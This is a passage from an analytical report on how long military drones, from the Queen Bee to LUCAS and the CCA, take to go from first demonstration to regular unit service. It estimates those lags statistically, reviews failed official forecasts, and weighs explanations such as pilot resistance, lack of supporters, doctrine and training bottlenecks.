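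Robotics Press' *LUCAS first combat use in Operation Epic Fury* dates the public unveiling of the LUCAS attack drone to July 2025, while The Jerusalem Post puts it late that year. The later dates are firmer. On 3 December 2025 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, announced in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) that it had formed a LUCAS squadron, four months after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster buying of cheap drones. CENTCOM's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025) reports that a warship launched one on 16 December. LUCAS first saw combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of Operation Epic Fury against Iran. If the July date is right, it went from unveiling to combat in about seven months.

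That is fast, but the record has some gaps. Central Command has published no figures on how many of the drones reached their targets. It describes LUCAS in its statement as "designed to operate autonomously", but a drone following a stored route is only flying automatically. The squadron is also a special unit under a special operations staff. Wartime use ends the lag, but ordinary units elsewhere were still waiting in October 2026, when *The Army's Plan for Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) described the Army's ideas for using LUCAS as still taking shape.

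The LUCAS squadron existed almost three months before the first strike, so the war did not bring LUCAS into service. Hegseth's order and the tension with Iran came earlier. LUCAS had one airframe, based on a foreign design that had already worked in war, and a regional command that wanted it. Replicator included several kinds of machine, had no single user and needed software that nobody had finished.

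Deliveries have grown since. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon release from November. According to the release, the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems has sent the region over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 sea drones this year. Of the over 25,000 items in the headline, more than 24,000 are equipment for stopping enemy drones. CENTCOM (2026) reports that its attack drone squadron also struck Iranian port facilities with uncrewed boats in July.

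### After the fighting, and before it is easy

Wartime adoption does not always last. The Navy's TDR-1 hit ships and shore positions in 1944 but was out of service within months, and the Lightning Bug flew thousands of missions over Asia before the Air Force put it in storage. The JB-2, an American copy of the V-1, was planned for use against Japan, but the war ended before it entered combat. The Mk 24 homing torpedo left US Navy service in 1948, according to WW2DB, an enthusiast site, but the Navy kept using homing torpedoes. It has introduced only one new torpedo without homing since 1944. The Navy still had enemy submarines to hunt, and it already had aircraft and crews to carry homing torpedoes.

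Wars also favour machines that are simple or based on existing designs. The V-1 was a steel tube with a simple engine, the FPV is a hobby drone with a bomb attached, and LUCAS copied a design that was already in use. The Mk 24 is the best counterexample, because its electronics were at the limit of what engineers could build in 1942. Even so, its designers chose passive homing, which was easier, and the active version came too late for the war. Judging wartime speed only by the weapons that saw combat leaves out the many that did not. Of the many American homing torpedoes in development during the war, only three were fired at an enemy.

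The same pattern holds for autonomy in Ukraine. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian units usually send three to eight drones against a single target, and that limits on communication and reliability make small teams of people and machines more practical than autonomous swarms. Ukraine is short of pilots and so has a strong reason to automate, but almost five years into Russia's invasion, its crews still choose most targets themselves.

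## How long has the lag been across all the cases, and how well was it predicted?

Fifteen of the systems described so far give a rough overall picture. About half reached an ordinary unit within five years of each system's first demonstration, and about two-thirds within ten. The five-year share falls to less than a third if the lag is counted from when anyone first demonstrated the function. Officials predicted the lag badly, and they were most wrong about the most ambitious machines.

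### Fifteen cases

The table shows lags in years, using the counting rules given earlier. A system "lasted" if it, or a successor doing the same job, stayed in regular service.

| System | Function | First demonstration | Outcome | Programme lag | Concept lag | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Bee | Target for naval gunners | 1935 | Fielded 1935–36 | Up to 1 | 3 to 3½ | Yes |
| TDR-1 | Attack on ships by remote control | April 1941 | Fielded September 1944 | About 3½ | About 3½ | No |
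| Firebee | Jet target | 1951 | Fielded by 1958 | Up to 7 | Up to 7 | Yes |
| QH-50 | Torpedo attack on submarines | 1960 | Fielded about 1963 | About 3 | About 3 | No |
| Lightning Bug | Photographing defended territory | Spring 1962 | Fielded August 1964 | Just over 2 | Just over 2 | No |
| BGM-34 | Firing guided missiles at ground targets | December 1971 | Cancelled by 1979 | None (cancelled after about 7) | Nearly 30 | Never fielded |
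| Phalanx | Automatic gun defence of a ship | 1973 | Fielded 1980 | About 7 | About 7 | Yes |
| Auto GCAS | Pulling a fighter out of a dive | 1997 | Fielded 2014 | About 17 | About 17 | Yes |
| Global Hawk | Day-long watch from high altitude | February 1998 | Fielded autumn 2001 | Up to 3¾ | At least 24 | Yes |
| Armed Predator | Firing guided missiles at ground targets | January 2001 | Fielded October 2001 | Under 1 | Nearly 30 | Yes |
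| X-45A | Stealthy jet attack on defended targets | 2004 | Cancelled 2006 | None (cancelled after about 2) | At least 22 | Never fielded |
| X-47B | Flying a jet drone from a carrier | July 2013 | Put into storage July 2015 | None (ended after 2) | At least 13 | Never fielded |
| QF-16 | Full-size fighter target | September 2013 | Fielded September 2016 | 3 | Earlier types already in service | Yes |
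| MQ-25 | Refuelling fighters in flight | 2021 | Unfinished | At least 5 | At least 5 | Undecided |
| CCA | Wingman to a crewed fighter | 2026, probably | Unfinished | Under 1 so far | At least 11 | Undecided |

The ten fielded systems took from under nine months to 17 years to reach a unit. The median lag was a little over three years. The mean was nearly five years, mostly because Auto GCAS took so long.

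Seven of the ten systems lasted, including the three that took longest to reach units (the Firebee, the Phalanx and Auto GCAS). The three that did not last, the TDR-1, the QH-50 and the Lightning Bug, had all reached units in under four years. Ten cases are too few to show that slower systems last longer, but reaching units quickly clearly did not guarantee that a system would stay in service.

Seven of 14 systems, or 50 per cent, reached a unit within five years. The 14 are those that have had five years to do so or whose outcome is already known, which excludes the CCA because its clock started only months ago. The ten-year share, which also excludes the MQ-25, is 9 out of 13, or 69 per cent.

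### The chance of fielding by a given year

A simple share of drones fielded within ten years ignores the MQ-25's five years of waiting. Medical statisticians have a standard way to use such partial histories. They also have a way to handle competing risks, which are events that rule out the one being studied. For a demonstrated drone, the event being studied is fielding and the competing risk is cancellation.

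The method adds up a small contribution from each year in which something was fielded:

chance of fielding by year t = sum, over the years up to t, of (share still undecided just before) × (number fielded that year ÷ number still undecided)

With each lag rounded to the nearest whole year, the first steps are:

1. Fourteen systems were undecided going into year 1, without the CCA. The armed Predator and the Queen Bee reached units, which contributes 100% × 2/14 = 14.3%. The share still undecided fell to 12/14, or 85.7%.
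2. Twelve were undecided going into year 2. The Lightning Bug reached a unit, which adds 85.7% × 1/12 = 7.1% and brings the total to 21.4%. The X-45A and X-47B programmes also ended that year, so the undecided share fell to 85.7% × 9/12 = 64.3%.
3. Nine were undecided going into year 3. The TDR-1, the QH-50 and the QF-16 reached units, which adds 64.3% × 3/9 = 21.4%. The total is now 42.9%.

The estimated chance of entering service reaches 50 per cent in year 4, when the Global Hawk is counted. The MQ-25 leaves the calculation after year 5 because its later outcome is unknown. In year 7 the Firebee and the Phalanx reached units and the BGM-34 programme ended, and the estimate rises to 68 per cent. Auto GCAS, the last system left, raises it to 77 per cent in year 17. The remaining 23 per cent is the estimated chance of cancellation.

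A cancelled programme like the MQ-25 should not be treated as one that has not been fielded yet. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains the mistake with breast cancer patients who are followed to see whether they develop ovarian cancer. A woman who has not developed it when the study closes still may, but a woman who has died of breast cancer cannot, so removing her from the count as if her future were unknown gives a wrong answer.

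| Years since demonstration | Cancellation as a competing outcome | Cancelled programmes treated as unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 56% |
| 10 | 68% | 78% |
| 17 | 77% | 100% |

The second method overstates success because it assumes that cancelled programmes would have done as well as those that survived. In year 2 it drops the X-45A and the X-47B from the count and in effect divides their chances of reaching a unit among the nine remaining systems. By year 17 it implies that every demonstrated system eventually reaches a unit, although three of these fifteen programmes had ended long before.

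### The concept clock

The concept clock can time 13 functions in the table. The BGM-34 and the armed Predator share one, and the QF-16 adds none because earlier conversions already did its job. Four of the 13 (31 per cent) reached a unit somewhere within five years of anyone's first demonstration. Six of 12 did so within ten years, leaving out aerial refuelling, which has had only five years since its first demonstration.

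Cancellation does not end the measured lag, so functions still waiting to enter service are unfinished cases, and the ordinary method for incomplete histories works here without correction.

The concept figures depend on two disputed dates. If Israel fired Mavericks from drones in 1973, as Clark claims, the lag for missile-firing drones would fall from nearly 30 years to under two. The Global Hawk's long concept lag depends on counting the Compass Cope test flights of the 1970s as a demonstration of the same function, though someone could argue that a demonstration requires useful pictures. If Clark is right and Compass Cope doesn't count, six of the 13 functions (46 per cent) would have reached a unit within five years, and the two clocks would give nearly the same result.

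### How far to trust these figures

The sample is hand-picked and probably makes the armed forces' record look better than it was. Historians tend to write about drones that fought or failed in an interesting way, and to leave out the dull failures. Ehrhard found that only one Air Force drone system, excluding target drones, became operational in the decades before 1994. The Air Force was directing 14 drone programmes in 1972 and had cancelled all of its own by 1979, but the table includes only one of those cancellations, the BGM-34. Adding a dozen more cancelled programmes, each ended within five years of its demonstration, would cut the five-year share from 50 to 27 per cent. That assumption is pessimistic, because some of those drones may never have demonstrated their function and so would not qualify for the table.

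Secret programmes could raise or lower the estimate. Ehrhard calculates that the intelligence agencies provided more than 40 per cent of American drone funding between about 1960 and 2000. One of their projects, a large stealthy reconnaissance drone called AARS, grew in cost until Congress cut all its versions in the early 1990s. The Lightning Bug, though, succeeded in secret, and an outsider making this table in 1963 would have missed it.

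LOCAAS, a munition that searched for vehicles by their shape, is excluded because the date the Air Force gave up on it is uncertain. Including it as a failure would lower the five-year share to 47 per cent. Excluding the three target drones, which already had customers waiting, would lower it to 45 per cent. Including the Mk 24 torpedo and the V-1 would raise it to 56 per cent.

Some of the dates are also debatable. If an Army or Navy unit was using Firebees before 1956, the five-year share becomes 57 per cent. Each lag is measured from a success, so the figures leave out the Kettering Bug and the Queen Wasp, which never worked well enough to be counted. The estimate therefore applies only to machines that have already worked, and the chance of fielding is lower for a machine whose development has just begun.

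Even a random sample of this size would give an imprecise estimate. With seven successes in 14, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 23 to 77 per cent. We can therefore rule out that a successful demonstration nearly always leads to quick adoption, or that it almost never does, but we can't distinguish a rate of one-third from a rate of two-thirds.

### Predicting the end of the pilot

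American and British leaders have been predicting the end of crewed combat aircraft since 1945. On the day of victory over Japan, General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, said that the next war might be fought by "airplanes with no men in them at all", according to Grant. The next war began in Korea five years later and was fought with crewed aircraft. Arnold had described pilotless war only as a possibility, and he had recently seen both the V-1 and his own service's pilotless bombers.

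Major General David Baker of the US Air Force told industrial leaders in 1956 that, except for certain missions, "the manned combat aircraft will become technically obsolete". Ehrhard explains that Baker meant ballistic missiles and pilotless cruise missiles would replace crewed nuclear bombers. That forecast was partly right, since missiles did take over much of the bombers' nuclear role, though the Air Force still flies crewed bombers. Writers on drones like Baker's remark, but it is poor evidence that anyone in 1956 expected drones to replace fighter pilots.

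Britain came closer to acting on such a forecast. Its 1957 defence white paper concluded that the Royal Air Force was unlikely to need a fighter more advanced than the one it was developing, because missiles would take over air defence. The Royal Air Force has since bought several generations of crewed fighters. In 2015 Ray Mabus, the US Navy secretary, said that the F-35 should be, and almost certainly would be, the last crewed strike fighter his department bought. The Navy kept planning a crewed successor, and in March 2025 the Air Force chose Boeing to build a new crewed fighter, the F-47. Mabus could still turn out to be right about the Navy because his claim has no deadline, but without one it is nearly useless as a forecast.

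Forecasts of decline have not been much more accurate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2010 Ehrhard told an audience that interest in drones had always been cyclical, "not progressive", and that the next low might come as American forces left Afghanistan. In 2021, the year they left, the Air Force was flying the Skyborg software that helped lead to the CCA.

### One-third by 2010

Congress set the boldest official target. *Public Law 106–398*, the defence act for fiscal 2001, was enacted in October 2000 and made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that one-third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet should be uncrewed by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015.

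People often describe these goals as stricter or broader than they were. A post on Military.com, *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), has Congress "mandating" the aircraft target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the ground target as 30 per cent of all Army vehicles. The definitions in the act were much narrower:

- The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 uncrewed aircraft able to get through working air defences.
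- Ground combat vehicles meant only those that the Army would buy through its Future Combat System, a planned family of new vehicles.
- An uncrewed system could be autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, but it had to be recoverable and reusable, so cruise missiles did not count.

A fleet is one-third uncrewed when it has half as many uncrewed aircraft as crewed ones, so 30 drones would have been enough for up to 60 crewed aircraft. The goal amounted to a few dozen stealthy drones, perhaps two squadrons, rather than a third of the Air Force.

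The target was ambitious but not absurd when Congress passed it. Boeing was already building the X-45A, and the Air Force's schedule in 2000 had units receiving the finished aircraft by fiscal 2011, roughly a year later than Congress wanted. The act also set aside $100 million for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to spend on demonstrations in the air and on the ground. The Air Force then changed the requirements, merged the project with the Navy's and cancelled it. By 2010 it had no known strike drone of this kind in service. It had also retired the F-117, leaving 20 B-2s, so about ten drones would have made up a third of the fleet, though the act still required 30.

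The ground goal failed more completely. The Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009, so the combat vehicles whose share Congress wanted to measure never entered service. Before the 2015 deadline, Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult (Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*).

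### Driverless vehicles

DARPA tried to speed up progress toward the ground goal with prize races for self-driving vehicles, and few demonstrations in this history improved as fast. In March 2004, no entrant got further than about seven and a half miles on a desert course of about 142 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. In November 2007, six finished a course through mock city streets with other traffic, and Carnegie Mellon University's won.

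Driving is harder for a machine than flying. An aircraft at 20,000 feet has almost nothing to hit, but a ground vehicle must constantly tell bushes from rocks and puddles from ditches. The racers also had easier conditions than soldiers would. In 2005 DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of GPS points two hours before the start, and nobody jammed the signal or buried bombs on the track.

The Army was slow to turn this ability into ordinary equipment. The most practical use was a convoy in which driverless trucks follow one with a driver. In a briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, the Army planned to give soldiers 70 such trucks for a one-year demonstration from the summer of 2019, almost 14 years after the first race that anyone finished. Under this report's rules that was still a demonstration, and it is not clear that any ordinary truck unit has since used the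 trucks in its normal work.

Armed robotic vehicles are further behind. In 2020 the Army was still experimenting to find out whether the technology was mature and its ideas for using the vehicles made sense. It planned a heavy version of 20 to 30 tons that could defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That vehicle would be too valuable to lose, so it would have to survive as well as a crewed one, which removes much of the reason for leaving out the crew. Around two decades after the goal became law, General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, told senators that the Army was "aggressively pursuing" uncrewed ground vehicles (CSET).

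Small ground robots entered service much faster. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Combat robots* describes American troops using them in Afghanistan and Iraq to scout caves and look under vehicles for explosives. A soldier steered these slow machines from a short distance, and losing one cost little. Their success did not advance the one-third goal, because they were not combat vehicles bought through the Future Combat System.

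### Schedules and roadmaps

Officials predicted demonstrations much better than they predicted fielding. The X-45A allows the clearest comparison because DARPA published a schedule before choosing a builder. FlightGlobal reported that the first flight was planned for the first three months of 2001 and a weapons test for 2002. In February 2000 the Air Force still expected the aircraft to fly in early 2001 (Sue Baker, *Unmanned combat air vehicle technologies mature at AFRL*, 2000). It flew in May 2002 and released its first guided bomb in 2004, so the flight forecast was off by roughly one year and the weapons forecast by roughly two.

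The Department of Defense's longer forecast, given as an aim in its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001), was that such an aircraft could attack air defences effectively and affordably around 2010. There was no such aircraft by then, and no American squadron has one today. Engineers can estimate how long a test programme will take from the work remaining, but whether the service will want the result six years later depends on wars, budgets and other aircraft that nobody on the project controls.

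The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) covered 25 years partly to allow for "the usual 15 years" between a laboratory demonstration and a fielded system. That is about five times the median lag of the fielded programmes in the table, but it is a sensible guess on the concept clock, where the estimated chance of fielding passes 50% somewhere between 7 and 17 years. The concept clock is the closer comparison because a laboratory demonstration usually comes well before the programme that finally delivers the machine. GAO's figure of over 12 years for major programmes to deliver a capability has a different starting point and covers ships and missiles as well as drones, so its similarity to the Pentagon's 15 years may be a coincidence.

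The roadmap erred in the other direction on numbers, forecasting too few drones. It listed 90 American military drones in the field and forecast 290 by 2010. In 2008 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said the military had more than 5,000, a 25-fold increase since 2001. His figures imply about 200 drones in 2001, more than twice the roadmap's total, so the two counts did not cover the same things. Gates probably included many small drones that soldiers launch by hand. Even so, growth was far faster than the roughly threefold increase forecast in the roadmap, which was written before the attacks of 11 September and the wars that followed.

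The same document expected combat drones to be able to take over the riskiest attacks on air defences from crewed aircraft, but the 25-year period it covered ended in 2025 without an American unit that does this. The Pentagon thus underestimated how many simple drones it would buy and overestimated how soon complex ones would take over pilots' work. Later forecasts were also too optimistic. The Triton reached IOC ten years later than the Navy had expected, and Replicator delivered hundreds of drones where officials had promised thousands. Officials seem to have been more optimistic about new and difficult roles than about drones in general, since the QF-16 was at most a year late.

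### AI forecasts have erred the other way

Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about artificial intelligence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, were among the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

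Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by its models, to a Millennium Prize problem.

These forecasts concern what software can do in a test, while the one-third goals and the Pentagon's schedules concern what an institution would buy, train people to use and keep. Todd also found that forecasters had been right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that the technical predictions in well-known AI scenarios held up much better than the political and cultural ones. The drone record is similar, with engineers off by a year or two on first flights and officials off by decades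 on squadrons.

Faster progress in software would shorten the part of the lag caused by immature technology, which held back the Lightning Bug's navigation and still limits driverless vehicles on rough ground. It would do much less to shorten the rest. The Air Force's goal of having 500 CCAs in service by 2032 depends on several years of budgets, two production lines and enough trained squadrons, and better flight software would not make any of these easier to secure.

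## Do services resist drones, or do drones lack users and missions?

Forecasts have been wrong mainly about when drones would enter squadron service, not when they would first fly, so much of the delay probably comes after a machine works, while a service decides whether it wants it. The most popular explanation is that pilots run the air forces and protect crewed aircraft. Other scholarly explanations stress a lack of supporters or missions, the influence of ideas, or the difficulty of reorganising a force around a new machine.

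On the American evidence, drone programs failed more often because few people in the services depended on them than because pilots opposed them. But pilots' habits and loyalties probably slowed the growth of the Predator force in the 2000s, when the aircraft had a mission, a war to fight in and plenty of money.

### Pilots and their cockpits

Services promote the people who do their central work, and those people later decide what to buy. Scharre (2014), in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, noted that every Air Force chief of staff had been a pilot, and that only two had come from outside the fighter and bomber forces. A drone that does a fighter's job threatens future flying posts and the value of skills these officers spent years acquiring. Scharre cites psychological research showing that intelligent people tend to ignore information that would put them at odds with their own group.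 If so, generals can sincerely underrate drones.

There is a good deal of evidence that the services have resisted drones. The Navy's presentation of the Predator drew laughter at Air Combat Command. Early drone pilots told Grant that crews paid small fines for calling the ground control station anything but a "cockpit". Two officers writing for War Room in about 2017 described low promotion rates among drone crews and a general sense that the service valued them less. Navy pilots earn grades for their carrier landings, so an aircraft that lands itself removes a source of status. Grant concluded that naval aviators were more opposed to drones than Air Force pilots were.

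Ehrhard looked for cases of Air Force pilots obstructing drones and found no significant ones. He argues that ballistic missiles threatened bomber crews' jobs far more than drones did. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called for missiles to replace almost all of the Air Force's 700 B-52 bombers, yet bomber generals built up the missile force. General George Brown, a chief of staff in the 1970s, told senators that he expected drones to have as little effect on pilot numbers as missiles had.

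The War Room article draws the opposite lesson from the missiles. It argues that the Air Force had little interest in them until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and the Air Force feared losing the mission to another service. The dates fit this poorly, since General Bernard Schriever had been running a dedicated Air Force missile organisation since 1954. Fear of rivals did matter, though, and Ehrhard reports the same motive for the Predator. General Fogleman, the chief of staff, wanted it partly because the Army looked likely to get it and was crashing its own Hunter drones at an alarming rate.

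Ehrhard was a special assistant to the Air Force chief of staff when his study appeared in 2010, which is a reason for some caution, although the research began as a doctoral dissertation. The study also covers events only up to 2000, so it misses the most serious dispute.

### Gates and the Predator patrols

When Robert Gates became defence secretary in December 2006, he already had a grievance against the Air Force. As CIA director in 1992, he had asked it to share the cost of a drone, and it had refused. He wrote in his memoir that he was told people join the Air Force to fly. The preface to Ehrhard's study points out that the service was then winding down its secret AARS drone, so it had not been ignoring the technology.

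By mid-2007 commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted far more video than they were getting. The Air Force was flying eight Predator patrols, each of which kept one aircraft over a war zone around the clock and required six crews and about 80 people. According to Grant, who draws on Defense Secretary Robert Gates's memoir, Gates pressed for 18 patrols within a year and later for 60, and added $2 billion to the Air Force's budget. He visited bases in Nevada, Iraq and Afghanistan and thought he saw unused capacity at all of them. In June 2008 he dismissed the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff, mainly over the mishandling of nuclear weapons, though Grant lists the quarrel over drones and fighters as another reason.

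The Air Force under Gates was interested in drones, but it apparently wanted control of them more than it wanted large numbers of them. In March 2007 General Michael Moseley, the chief of staff Gates later dismissed, proposed that the Air Force manage all the Pentagon's medium- and high-altitude drone programmes. The Army and Navy objected strongly, according to Airforce Technology.

The number of patrols rose quickly after the dispute. HistoryNet reported around 2010 that the Air Force was flying more than 40 patrols, would train more crews for drones than for fighters or bombers that year, and planned to reach 65 patrols by 2012. The service could hardly have multiplied its patrols fivefold in about three years if trained people had been the only limit, so Gates was probably right that it could have done more. But the rapid growth strained crews. According to War Room, they worked long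 shifts, pilots were exhausted and many resigned. In 2015 the Air Force got permission to cut temporarily from 65 patrols to 60 so that it could relieve crews and staff its training units.

The Air Force also had military reasons for its reluctance. Officers told Grant that the service saw the Predator as a "one trick pony", useful only where nobody could shoot it down. The service was also trying to pay for the F-22, the F-35 and a new bomber. Plans for troop numbers in both wars kept changing, so nobody could say how many patrols the country would need in five years. Gates's critics were judging the Predator by its value in a possible war with China, while he was concerned with the wars of 2007.

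In early 2011 Gates warned that some officers hoped to return to what they considered normal once he left. Armed Forces Journal's *Unloved aerial vehicles* (2012) argued that the Air Force had begun doing so within months. Scharre complained of cuts to the Predator and Reaper fleet. Patrols do not appear to have collapsed, however, since a drop from 65 to 60 still left more than seven times as many as in mid-2007.

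### Money without supporters

Ehrhard's explanation is that drones lacked a constituency, meaning people inside the service, from mechanics and crews up to the chief of staff, whose work depends on a system and who argue for it. Several chiefs of staff liked drones, but chiefs serve for only a few years, and hardly anyone below them had a career that depended on the aircraft.

American drone development did not lack funding. *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports Ehrhard's estimate that the Air Force paid for two-thirds of it between 1954 and 2000. His study puts the figure at over 60 per cent from about 1960, but this includes projects that the Air Force shared with intelligence agencies. Those agencies supplied over 40 per cent of the funding, twice as much as the next largest source, so the Air Force's own budget probably supplied around a fifth. The two-thirds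 figure is therefore better evidence of the service's involvement than of its willingness to pay.

Outside money from the National Reconnaissance Office, which Ehrhard calls a "rich uncle", helps explain why the Lightning Bug lacked supporters. Officers who wanted the drone did not have to argue for it over fighters and bombers in the Air Force's budget, and only a few senior officials and specialised crews knew about it. When the office handed over its aircraft in 1974, the crewed U-2 thrived but the drones disappeared.

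Reformers made things worse in 1993 by moving drones from the services to a new Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office, which controlled about $2 billion a year for crewed and uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft. About three-quarters of the money went to crewed aircraft, so spending on drones could grow only by cutting programmes with established supporters in Congress and industry. The office's director tried to shift money to drones and antagonised those supporters. The Pentagon closed the office in 1998. Ehrhard concludes that the office had weakened what little support for drones the services had.

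The Predator began under this system with almost no backing from any service. Fogleman then gave it support that earlier drones had lacked. He formed a squadron in August 1995, four months before the Pentagon's requirements council chose the Air Force to run the programme, and assigned it experienced pilots so that nobody could blame the crews if the aircraft failed. The first squadron commander had to set up almost everything, including parts bins and test-flight procedures. By the time Gates wanted more patrols, the Air Force had people who knew how to fly the Predator.

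In a 2010 talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Ehrhard said that interest in drones runs in cycles. That fits the period he studied, when each surge left few units behind. A force with its own squadrons, budget line and career field is much harder to dismantle than one that depends on a secret agency's money.

### Ten programmes compared

Grant tested the rival theories on his ten Air Force and Navy programmes. He rated each drone high, medium or low on its autonomy, flight performance, mission, technical sophistication and payload, and used his judgement to average the ratings. He classed the outcome as no adoption, weak adoption or strong adoption. Strong adoption required the service to bring the drone into one of its core fighting branches. He searched documents and interviews for 18 possible influences, including foreign threats, laws, promotion policies and attitudes to weapons.

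| Grant's rating | Air Force | Navy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | DarkStar, X-45 | X-47, UCLASS | None adopted |
| Medium | Global Hawk, Reaper | Fire Scout, Triton | All adopted |
| Low | Predator | Pioneer | Both adopted, though the Navy gave up the Pioneer in 2002 |

The drones that services adopted had a military problem to solve, steady funding and technology mature enough for the job. If funding dropped sharply for more than a year, the programme's requirements changed. In ordinary times, supporters in the service, Congress, the Pentagon and industry had the most influence. A crisis could override their influence, but only for months. Culture mainly affected how firmly a service adopted a drone.

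Grant acknowledges that he had no measure of how much each influence mattered and relied on judgement. He also notes that many records are secret, that the study leaves out Army programmes, and that most of the Navy interviews were with officers and academics who happened to be at his own school.

A bigger difficulty is that the services rejected all four of the most advanced drones in the table and adopted the other six, so any trait that sets the advanced group apart fits the results equally well. Those four used the least mature technology and were not a response to an urgent threat, which supports Grant. But three of them were also meant to do the work of crewed strike aircraft, so the theory of cockpit protection would predict their rejection too.

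Grant also widened his test as he went. He first asked whether an outside threat had exceeded what a service could handle, but found this too narrow and began counting any gap or problem. Almost any adopted drone would pass the wider test, because services seldom buy equipment without naming a use for it.

### Ideas and their champions

In their 2025 book, *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald ask instead why the United States bought some uncrewed systems and not others. They emphasise two beliefs. One is that technology transforms war in sudden leaps and that whoever moves first wins. The other is that the American public will not tolerate casualties, so machines should replace people in danger.

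Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon research office for decades, spread the first belief. His office translated Soviet writing on automated warfare in the 1980s, and he cultivated junior officers and officials who later became powerful. He and his followers wanted long-range sensors and missiles for a war against a major power. The second belief grew after Vietnam and became more influential than the first during the wars after 2001. The United States therefore built a large force of precise, remotely piloted aircraft and invested much less in missiles and mines, a mixture described in the book as poorly suited to a war like Ukraine's. None of the other theories explains that mixture as well.

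The book also gives service identity a large role, sometimes in slowing adoption and sometimes in encouraging it. It argues that the Air Force adopted drones because it was insecure about its place as an independent service. That would fit both Fogleman's bid for the Predator and Moseley's 2007 proposal.

Reviewers of Schneider and Macdonald's book have found gaps in its argument. Hutto, writing in an Air University journal, thought the causal process ambiguous, because the book credits skilled advocates while wars and other outside shocks seem to explain most of the change. Rhodes, writing for the Australian Army, wanted more on operational demand. He noted that the Predator was not advanced but could keep watch longer than any crew could. Coventry, writing in the CIA's own journal, objected that the book almost ignores the CIA, which flew the Predator's predecessor over Bosnia. That omits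 the most important test of a theory built around the armed services.

The Lightning Bug is evidence that concern about casualties helps drones get adopted, since its sponsors wanted above all to avoid another captured pilot. The X-45 is evidence against the view that expecting a revolution in warfare has the same effect, because the Air Force cancelled it despite enthusiastic backing from people who expected one.

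### Who commands it, who trains on it, who gives something up?

Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an organisation must change to use it. Grant thinks the Predator supports this theory. Each aircraft was cheap, but a patrol took 80 people, so 65 patrols would take about 5,200. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the related argument in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that advanced drones depend on infrastructure and skilled people that many countries lack.

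Capacity can also mean the ability to change quickly. *Exploring Military UAV Innovation Strategies* compares the state-led American approach with Ukraine's, which grew out of civil society. It concludes that either can work, and that a lasting advantage depends on institutions that can improve equipment faster than the enemy adapts.

Drones can lack doctrine, the agreed way of fighting, as well as people. The services disagreed, for example, over who should give the Predator its orders. The Air Force wanted it under the commander of all air operations in a theatre, usually one of its own generals. The Army and Marine Corps feared that their requests would then come last. They favoured a common control system that would let a ground unit take over the aircraft and its cameras, which would have left the Air Force paying for the Predator and handling little more than take-off and landing. In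 October 1998 the Air Force got the Pentagon to reverse an order to install the full system. The Air Force had a similar argument internally, because its intelligence staff wanted drones to watch one place for weeks while its operations staff wanted to send them after targets that appeared suddenly.

Training was the tightest bottleneck during the expansion. The Air Force allowed only pilot-qualified officers to fly the Predator, citing the rules for using force and for flying in shared airspace. Congress blamed this restriction for the pilot shortage and, in the defence act for 2017, ordered the service to train enlisted drone pilots. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, a former head of Air Force intelligence, replied that more recruits would not help because the Air Force lacked instructors, who were busy flying missions. The Air Force then opened only the unarmed Global Hawk to enlisted pilots,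 although its units already had more officer pilots than they needed. Otto's point about instructors was sound, but the choice of the Global Hawk suggests that the service was also protecting the officer's role.

A new drone also takes money, people or space from something else. Grant found that the Navy caused resentment when it moved some crews of the P-3 patrol aircraft to the Triton against their will. The CCA raises all these questions at once, because a fighter pilot will command it in the air while other people launch, maintain and train with it. But its experimental unit can work on the answers before a war, whereas the Predator's first squadron took over a combat operation within about a year of forming.

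### Cases that separate the explanations

The Army's Gray Eagle and the Air Force's Predator are almost the same aircraft, so they show what difference the service makes. Both services bought them willingly but used them very differently, as Scharre describes:

- Army enlisted soldiers directed the Gray Eagle from a console, and it took off and landed automatically. Air Force officers flew the Predator with a joystick.
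- The Air Force flew most missions from the United States. The Army sent its operators to the war zone, and so needed about two more at home for each one deployed.
- The Army was preparing a station from which one operator could control two aircraft. Gates ordered nearly $50 million of work on the same idea in 2010, and by 2014 the Air Force had not complied.

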